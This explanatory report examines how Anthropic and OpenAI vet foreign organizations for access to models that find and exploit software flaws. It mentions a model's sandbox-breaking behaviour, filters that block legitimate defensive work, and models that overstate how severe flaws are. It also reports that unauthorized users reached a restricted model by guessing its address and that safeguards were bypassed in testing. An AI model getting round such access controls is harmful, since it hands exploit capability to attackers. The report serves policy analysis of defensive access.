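# Vetting foreign organizations for early access to AI models that find software vulnerabilities

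## What do these models do, and why are they given out selectively?

Some recent AI models can read a program, find vulnerabilities in it and write working attacks on them, with little human help. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something its owner did not permit. The companies that build these models (the developers) have been reluctant to give everyone the same version. They give some organizations early access, meaning use of a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public does not have. An applicant is an organization that asks for early access, and a partner is one that the developer accepts. OpenAI started one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing.

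Both developers are American, but a lot of the software and infrastructure worth defending is foreign. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners based in more than 15 countries. A developer therefore has to decide which organizations, in which countries, to trust with a tool that is useful for both attack and defence. If it trusts the wrong one, the damage depends partly on where a vulnerability is in its life cycle when the wrong person learns of it.

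### From discovery to installed fix

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. (CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center, has coordinated the handling of software flaws since 1988.) Suppose a researcher discovers that a web browser mishandles memory when a page runs an unusual script. The flaw is a zero-day because the browser's maker has not yet issued a fix. An attacker who knows about the flaw has the greatest advantage at this point, because every copy of the browser is vulnerable and probably nobody is watching for the attack.

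Finding software vulnerabilities used to take scarce experts and a lot of patience. With the new models, it depends much more on how much computing someone will pay for. By early June 2026, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities. Some of that score could reflect memorization, because published flaws may be in the model's training data. Pogorelec also quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. His comparison avoids this problem because Mozilla was scanning its own Firefox browser for flaws it did not yet know about.

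Next the researcher has to show that the flaw is real. An exploit is code, or a method, that makes practical use of a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is the minimal kind, often just a file that crashes the program. A crash can be far from a useful attack. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach the bug, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. They tested models on 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs scripts in Chrome. Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April, managed to run code of its own choosing in 21 of them, and no other model did so in any of them on the same test harness. In its internal testing, Anthropic worried most about this skill at building full exploits, more than the skill at finding flaws, and it was one of the main reasons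 for the restricted release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken Mythos Preview with a score of 100% on the same benchmark.

The researcher now reports the flaw privately to the browser's maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the maker is hard to reach or several makers share the faulty code. Someone on the receiving side confirms the report, ranks it against the others in the queue, and starts on a patch. Under the usual arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed date. The embargo is the period in which only a chosen group knows of the flaw. That group can include outside companies. Microsoft, for example, tells selected security vendors about vulnerabilities before its fixes are public, through its Active Protections Program (MAPP).

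An attacker who gets hold of an embargoed report doesn't have to find the flaw. The report explains it and may include a proof of concept, and users have no patch to install. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* makes the general point that knowledge of a flaw can help adversaries when users have no remedy.

Models can help during the embargo, and many Glasswing partners use theirs to write patches. But they also make the embargo harder to manage, because they find flaws faster than people can fix them. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. By June, Anthropic said the slow part of security work had become verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities. This somewhat complicates vetting, because a partner with a strong model and a slow repair process accumulates many undisclosed flaws that can still be exploited.

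Once a fix comes out, the danger rises for a while, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. A flaw at this stage is called an N-day, and the time between the fix becoming public and users installing it is called the patch gap. Attackers used to need a good part of that gap to build an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw of 2023 took about two weeks.

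They then measured how long a model needs to turn a public security fix into a working exploit. For Firefox, they gave each model the public code changes for 18 security fixes, plus the program before and after each fix. They counted a proof of concept only if it crashed the old version but not the new one. Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and succeeded on 14 of the 18 flaws. It finished its first full exploit in just under an hour and had eight in roughly 12 hours. The median time between a fix for one of these flaws appearing in Mozilla's public code and reaching users in a release was 19 days.

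Windows was a harder target because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Mythos Preview still turned eight of 21 flaws in the core of the system into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. These tests cover turning flaws into working attacks, which used to need rare expertise, but not the rest of a real campaign, such as choosing victims, delivering the attack and avoiding detection.

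The last phase is installation, when the attacker's advantage shrinks as each machine is patched. Xiao and colleagues cite Microsoft's Autopatch service as a fast example. It sends a patch to 90% of enrolled devices after about seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Medical devices and industrial controllers can take far longer.

A leaked vulnerability report is most valuable between the discovery of the flaw and the publication of the patch. After that, a partner's discretion protects little, because anyone with a capable model and a few thousand dollars can learn much the same thing from the patch.

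### How far the capability goes

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak path built in for models to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both OpenAI models, broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage, and the medians were 15.4 hours and $168.

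AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows roughly what an unrestricted user could do, which is more than a member of the public could. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration as a caveat. The models' abilities were still limited as of September, when the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard. The model solved none in the top "elite" class.

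### The same request from attacker and defender

Developers choose which organizations get these models because the models can't reliably distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. If they could, a developer could release one version to everybody and have it refuse the attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may be the first step of responsible patching or of breaking into somebody else's system. The model has no good way to check whether the code is the user's, and much important software is open source, so anyone can paste it in.

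Defenders also need exploits, though asking for one sounds more suspicious. They use exploits to learn which of several hundred reported bugs an attacker could really use, and in penetration tests, where a hired team attacks a client's network to find its weak points before real attackers do.

Developers filter requests, and the filters have improved a good deal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks tasks like penetration testing and writing exploits. So at Anthropic, at least, early access now helps less with finding flaws than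 with proving and using them.

Filters like these let through some disallowed requests and block some legitimate ones. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk Astra out of its restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Anthropic likewise accepts that its filters block some harmless uses in exchange for a wider safety margin. Loosening a filter helps the defenders it was obstructing but also lets more attackers through, which is a reason to keep a second, more permissive version and vet those who apply for it.

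### What a partner can leak

A partner can let three different things escape, and they call for different precautions.

One thing that can leak is knowledge of a particular flaw. An employee might forward a report, a government might demand it, or an intruder might read the bug tracker. Leaked knowledge can't be taken back, but it is worth little once the maker has published a patch and users have installed it. The sensible response to a suspected leak is therefore to hurry the fix.

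Another is use of the model, when an outsider runs it through the partner's account or systems. The developer can end this by cancelling the account if access is hosted, meaning that partners use the model on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud provider and never receive the model itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* offers Mythos Preview this way, through the company's own interface and three cloud platforms.

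Cutting off access only works if the developer notices the leak, however. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a small group in a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, and the group still had access when Bloomberg's report appeared. The group had apparently not used the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. If the group had searched for zero-days, it would have kept any it found even after losing access, and it could have found more the longer its access lasted.

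The third is the model itself, meaning the file of numbers (the weights) that a computer needs to run it. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, remove the safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't shut it off. Such a theft matters less only as other developers catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. But a partner with hosted access has no copy, so a thief would have to break into the developer or its cloud provider. Vetting for programmes that offer only hosted access is therefore mostly about what partners do with the flaws they learn of and who else gets to use their accounts.

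### Judging the applicant

A developer wants to know what an applicant intends and whether it can keep a secret. It can rarely observe either, so it relies on proxies it can check, such as the applicant's country, owners, sector and record. OpenAI openly calls its programme an "identity and trust-based framework". A developer relying on these proxies will make two kinds of error: false admissions, where it accepts an organization that misuses the access or leaks, and false refusals, where it turns away one that would have used the access well.

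Every proxy excludes some safe applicants and admits some risky ones. A rule against applicants from a hostile state would keep out some real risks, but also the team that maintains hospital software there. It would do nothing about a careless firm at home, and the April intruders had help from one of Anthropic's own contractors. Ownership is also an unreliable guide, since a state shareholder can be a passive pension fund or an arm of the security services, and a company with no state shares may still take orders from the government.

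An applicant's sector mostly shows how much it needs protection. Anthropic estimates that for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to protect them, but it isn't evidence that they can keep a secret, which is presumably why Anthropic also makes each of them meet its security requirements first. A record of finding and fixing flaws seems the most informative of the four, but it favours organizations that have already had the chance to build one, and it is little help in judging newly hired engineers.

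Better evidence can reduce both false admissions and false refusals. With the same evidence, a stricter threshold reduces false admissions only by increasing false refusals, which are harder to notice. A false admission may lead to a public incident. When a developer wrongly refuses a foreign water utility, a flaw stays in the utility's software until somebody else finds it, and even then few people would connect it to the refusal. A developer that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to become too strict.

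## How do AI developers choose their partners now?

Anthropic and OpenAI at first chose partners in different ways. In February 2026 OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber to people who could pass an automated identity check. In April Anthropic itself picked about 50 organizations for Project Glasswing, mostly because so many others depend on their software. By December both companies were taking applications, sorting applicants into tiers, and giving the top tier the fewest restrictions. Both publish long lists of what applicants have to supply but say very little about which countries they accept.

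### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic named eleven outside organizations that would have access to its model Mythos Preview: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised the whole group up to $100 million of free usage, and expected them to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests.

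At that point, Anthropic invited only maintainers of open-source software to apply, through a separate programme called Claude for Open Source. It published no rule about nationality, but it named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. An organization from one of those countries would presumably have had little chance of being chosen, but that is a guess from the tone of the announcement.

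The roughly 150 organizations that joined on 2 June were more varied than the partners named in April, which were mostly technology companies. The new group added organizations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organizations, including governments, rely on. According to Anthropic, a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and it estimated that more than 100 million people could be affected.

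A developer that ranks candidates by the number of people affected will tend to favour large countries and exporters of software. A power company in a country of five million people can't come near 100 million through its own customers, even if the whole country depends on it. A software vendor in a small country can reach more people because hospitals abroad can use its products. Anthropic gave the 100 million figure as an estimate for most partners, not as a minimum, so it may well have accepted smaller organizations.

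Anthropic did not publish its security requirements for partners with the announcement, so outsiders couldn't judge whether, for example, a poorly funded water utility could realistically meet them.

Anthropic didn't name the new partners' home countries either, but it said that most of the partners also provided critical infrastructure to many other countries. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. If so, Anthropic was willing to admit international public bodies as well as companies.

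US export controls then cut off access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in June. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the government was lifting them. By August, Anthropic was expanding Glasswing with the US government. The company was looking for organizations that protect critically important infrastructure and meet strict security requirements, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

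In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even a few hundred partners would be a small fraction of that number, and nobody can hand-pick that many. In October the company announced that Glasswing's members would move into the top tier of a larger programme that takes applications.

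### The Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program (CVP) relaxes the filters on Anthropic's models for people and organizations it has checked. Until October, the program covered only the Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) is a first-hand account of joining during that period. Van de Meer, who writes a German technology blog, applied after one of Anthropic's filters stopped his session on 26 September and switched the work to a weaker model. He went through an identity check and apparently had access the same day.

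On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers to its Cyber Verification Program and added Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The rules below come from Anthropic's help article *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood on 2 December; the company keeps revising it.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Both individuals and organizations can apply. An individual needs a paid plan and a physical government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and one of its administrators has to submit the application. All applicants describe the security work they do and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

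In April, Anthropic reserved an earlier model for about 50 organizations. Now a freelance bug hunter with a passport can apply for access to a newer one, Mythos 5.2. All three access tiers include the same models but have different safeguards. Mythos should still refuse to develop exploits for someone with Defense Access.

Red Team Access permits exploit development, penetration testing and the building of offensive tools. Only organizations can apply, with up to 75 users each, and Anthropic asks them to prove that they do this kind of work. An established testing firm needs one of the following in its own name:

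- authority to assign numbers in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list
- a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO

A smaller firm without any of these can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, for example with an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide certificates, published work or a redacted report from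 an earlier test.

Government teams can apply too, and they face the same requirements as in-house teams, except that they don't need to provide proof of a security programme. Anthropic's published rules don't restrict this route to the US government.

The requirements don't by themselves shut out foreign applicants. CHECK is a British government scheme and FedRAMP an American one, so those two help few firms elsewhere, but a good researcher anywhere can earn a credit in the CVE list, and the route for smaller firms is in principle open anywhere too. However, the requirements all test whether the applicant exists and is competent. A firm could meet every one even if its government could order it to hand over what it finds. Anthropic's list doesn't include shareholders either, though a reviewer could use a registration number to look them up where the national register is public.

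Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer infrastructure. It allows up to 25 users. Applicants must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to be content with Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application in depth with the US government and has no target for how long this takes.

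Each tier also has security requirements, and the applicant attests that it meets them. For Red Team Access, these include company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks. An attestation is weak evidence because a careless organization can sign one as easily as a careful one. Anthropic does enforce a few of the rules through its software. In its developer console, the permissive settings stay off until the customer has fixed the type of login credentials, and an organization that exceeds its user limit loses access everywhere until it is back within the limit.

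Every tier prohibits certain activities, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and causing physical damage. Partners also need separate approval to use their access to serve customers.

A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and keeps any lower tier of access that Anthropic has granted. The company describes no appeal to a different reviewer. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

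None of this explains how Anthropic treats an applicant's country. The best evidence is an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, which listed reasons an organization might not get access. One was the environment the organization operates in, where Anthropic said it considered the local legal and regulatory situation, the risk that somebody might divert the capabilities, and "the risk that access could be compelled". It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or put them to another use.

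This is the closest either company has come in its published rules to admitting that a partner's home government can count against the partner. The list was no longer in the article by 2 December. Anthropic may have dropped the factors or kept using them without publishing them. The second seems likelier, because its top tier involves a joint review with the US government. A rule about compelled access would also be hard to give up, because even an honest applicant could be forced to hand over access.

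Vetted access may soon matter more. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Two days later, Mythos 5.2 was still available in every tier under the CVP rules. If Anthropic builds newer models during the pause and shares them, a vetted programme would be the natural way to do it. An applicant that failed the vetting would then fall further behind than it does today.

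### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI has renamed and rearranged its programme several times. Trusted Access for Cyber began in February with automated identity checks. In April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company added higher tiers for users willing to do more to prove they were defenders. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reported that OpenAI was releasing the model first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

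Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity initiative, followed in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes its three levels of model access. Trusted Access for Cyber became the rules for getting into the upper two, and applicants now fill in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, introduced the tiers' present names. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, while Daybreak Red is for those who do advanced vulnerability research and authorized attacks. OpenAI restricts its models with filters that screen requests and block suspicious ones, and it also trains the models themselves to refuse some requests. Blue removed the filters for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model at the time, but left the trained refusals in place. Red added access to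 GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse much less.

OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI's earlier specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. Mistakenly admitting an attacker to Blue therefore gave them little extra help with this kind of work. The same mistake at Red gave them help with almost all of these requests, so it makes sense to spend most of the vetting effort there.

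On November 5 OpenAI added another selection step within Red by releasing GPT-6 Cyber first to a selected group of Red customers, with the rest to follow. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding and confirming exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI rated it Critical in its risk framework, one category above its predecessor.

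As of 30 November, a partner's tier at OpenAI determines which models it gets and how much they refuse. All Red users get the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Blue users get the newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its standard safeguards, which OpenAI relaxes only for Red users. Anthropic, by contrast, offers its newest Mythos model at every tier.

An enterprise applies through OpenAI's product, and an administrator must approve and submit the application. Governments and individuals have their own routes. OpenAI may ask about the applicant's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it wants to do, and which OpenAI account or workspace it would use. It then weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor resembles Anthropic's reason for choosing the Glasswing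 partners, since both consider the benefit to others. An applicant's country would most naturally fall under risk, which OpenAI doesn't define.

Individuals must be at least 18, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. They can get only Blue. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but by the end of November it was accepting only businesses for Red, with a few exceptions.

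OpenAI also controls where a partner uses the model. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* required an organization to reserve a workspace for internal security work and keep customer-facing products out of it. If a company ran its public chatbot from the same account, outsiders might reach the less restricted model through the chatbot. A company that serves customers from its account can now switch Daybreak on only for particular internal projects and users. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests through the programming interface must also come from network addresses that OpenAI has approved in advance.

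Partners may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell their access, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission.

Applicants who fail have little recourse. OpenAI lets some of them repeat the identity check, but its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. At least once, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and apologized. It told those users to verify again but did not promise to restore their access.

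### Access without direct use of the model

Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models, were launch partners of Anthropic's Glasswing and also sell access to Mythos through their cloud platforms. Anthropic still vets the cloud customers, who must apply to it and link their Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry accounts to their applications. OpenAI has the same rule for customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service. A foreign organization therefore can't avoid the developer's vetting by buying access from a local cloud reseller.

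An organization may be able to benefit from the model without joining a programme. In August Anthropic argued that risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a particular output, such as a patch. It began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, and started working with security companies to put the model into their tools.

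The CVP rules now distinguish several kinds of service to customers. In a managed service, the partner's staff run the model, and the customer gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, the customer uses a tool but can't instruct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both, but it accepts constrained products only at the Defense tier. It approves each service separately and doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model freely.

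OpenAI has a similar arrangement, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Approved partners can use its models in security products, managed services and client work, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

A foreign hospital that would never pass the vetting for direct access could reasonably use a managed service instead. Nobody at the hospital could then turn the model on another target. But the hospital would still receive a list of its own vulnerabilities, which it could leak as easily as a full partner could. The arrangement also shifts part of the screening to the security company. The published rules don't make clear how carefully these companies must check their customers abroad, or whether some countries are off limits.

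Both developers also offer direct help. Anthropic (2026) announced in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that it would scan open-source projects for free and send engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access, training and support over six months. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, describes the scheme as global and aimed first at defenders who are short of resources. Defenders still need approval, and the subsidy doesn't help those in regions where Daybreak is unavailable.

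### The programmes side by side

| | Project Glasswing (from April 2026) | Cyber Verification Program (2 December) | OpenAI Daybreak (30 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose partners; open-source maintainers could apply separately | By application; individuals can get the lowest tier only | By application; individuals can get Blue only |
| Evidence required | Proof of meeting security requirements that Anthropic did not publish | Identity or business registration; for higher tiers, proof of testing work, permission to test, and attested security controls | Identity, intended use and security capabilities; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
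| Foreign applicants | New partners in June came from more than 15 unnamed countries | No published country list; US government joins Specialized reviews | Unavailable in some unnamed regions; separate route for governments |
| Published criteria | Harm that an attack on the partner's code could do | Detailed for each tier; the October list of refusal factors is gone | Four broad factors |
| Appeal | None published | None published; can reapply after seven days | Support staff cannot override or explain decisions; some applicants can retry |

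### What outsiders can't tell about country

Both companies accept some foreign applicants, and both have rules or practices that exclude others. Little else is public. Anthropic has not named the 15 or more countries its June partners come from. OpenAI has confirmed that Daybreak isn't available everywhere and that it may add regions later, but its guidance doesn't list the excluded places. OpenAI also asks on its request form whether the applicant is a government entity or directly supports one. This suggests that it treats such applicants differently, but doesn't show whether a friendly country's ministry can get access more easily than a hostile country's.

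The US government's role in Specialized Access is also unclear. Anthropic said in October that it was working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. The wording implies that the two decide foreign eligibility at this tier together. It doesn't show whether officials can veto a particular applicant or apply a list of approved countries.

Individual cases are weak evidence. Van de Meer's experience shows that someone writing in Germany could join the older CVP, which is no surprise. The reports of failure are harder to interpret. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person couldn't complete the identity check and pointed out that Saudi Arabia was on the company's list of supported countries. Another said that after they had tried many times to photograph a Korean national ID, the system would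 no longer start the check. Either person could have run into a rule about their country, a scanner that reads some documents badly, or an ordinary software fault.

A developer has some reason to keep its country rules vague, because a precise list would show an intelligence service exactly where to register a front company. But the service would probably work that out after a few test applications, which it has the resources to submit. An honest utility that gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether to send a better certificate, apply through a foreign subsidiary, or give up.

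## What is lost when foreign defenders are left out?

A refused organization loses a chance to repair its software before somebody attacks it with a similar model. How much it loses depends on how much it would have repaired in time, and on whether other people's repairs would have protected it anyway. Results from partners already admitted give some idea of both.

### What the partners found and fixed

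Anthropic's May count of more than 10,000 serious flaws has since grown a lot. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities that Glasswing found between April and July, plus 5,500 from scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical. The figures come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

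These totals count flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that outsiders can't see what companies like Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. But the indirect evidence is fairly encouraging. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches.

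Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large software organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. The total reached around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Big vendors usually publish a flaw in their own product once they have a fix, so much of the rise probably consists of flaws that were fixed. Some of it may come from more people looking for bugs, as Epoch AI notes, and not all of them used Mythos.

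Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely, and there patches lag far behind reports. By 22 May, according to a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629, according to the disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460. Some of those reports are wrong, because no outside firm checked 3,225 of the 5,087 before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

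*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a harsher count of only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes since September. The September number comes from an earlier post by the same VulnCheck researcher, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). But most of the 37,966 are candidates that nobody has checked yet, and the 217 are only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Repairs are slow but haven't stalled, since the dashboard's broader count rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months.

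VulnCheck's other criticism is harder to answer. The company tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The early fixes may have worked, but attackers might never have bothered with most of these flaws anyway. In that case, the totals make the programme look more protective than it is.

### Why repair limits the gain

When a model finds a possible flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that no fix already exists, and write it up for the maintainer. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic hired six outside firms to do the checking, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, about 17%. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

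Poor reports make the queue longer. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Garrity found that, where both Claude and the maintainer had rated a flaw, Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Overload can therefore end the secrecy that vetting is supposed to protect, at least for less severe flaws.

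Organizations that fix their own code move much faster than open-source projects. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

This suggests choosing partners more for their ability to fix vulnerabilities than for their skill at finding them. A foreign payments company whose engineers can change its software quickly is a better candidate than a domestic consultancy that would send volunteer maintainers another thousand reports. A developer could ask each applicant how long its last few serious fixes took, from the first report to installation. An applicant with no engineers to spare would learn of vulnerabilities it can't fix, so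 it probably needs money or staff before it needs a stronger model.

Public models can already search code, so an organization refused early access mostly loses help with proving that a flaw is dangerous, which is part of the slow work of checking flaws. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 tasks of a cybersecurity benchmark at the first prompt for users outside the verification programme. They blocked 46 tasks in the Defense tier and none in the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34.

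### Which repairs protect people in excluded countries

A fix to shared software protects everyone who installs it, including people in countries with no partner organizations. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and put up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Maintainers have patched it.

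The flaws listed on Anthropic's dashboard include some in the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL, the database PostgreSQL, and DHIS2, a health information system that many poorer countries use. Fixing these flaws also helps countries that are left out, so they lose less than one would expect from their number of partners.

Somebody still has to install the fix, however, and in the meantime the published patch helps attackers find the flaw. A hospital that takes three months to update may be less safe during those months than when nobody knew about the flaw, so more discoveries elsewhere can temporarily increase its risk. Flaws in shared software can also cause trouble in many places at once. Cerrudo (2026) reported in *PHP Vulnerability Fallout After European Government Websites Go Offline* that critical flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, forced European government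 websites offline in October.

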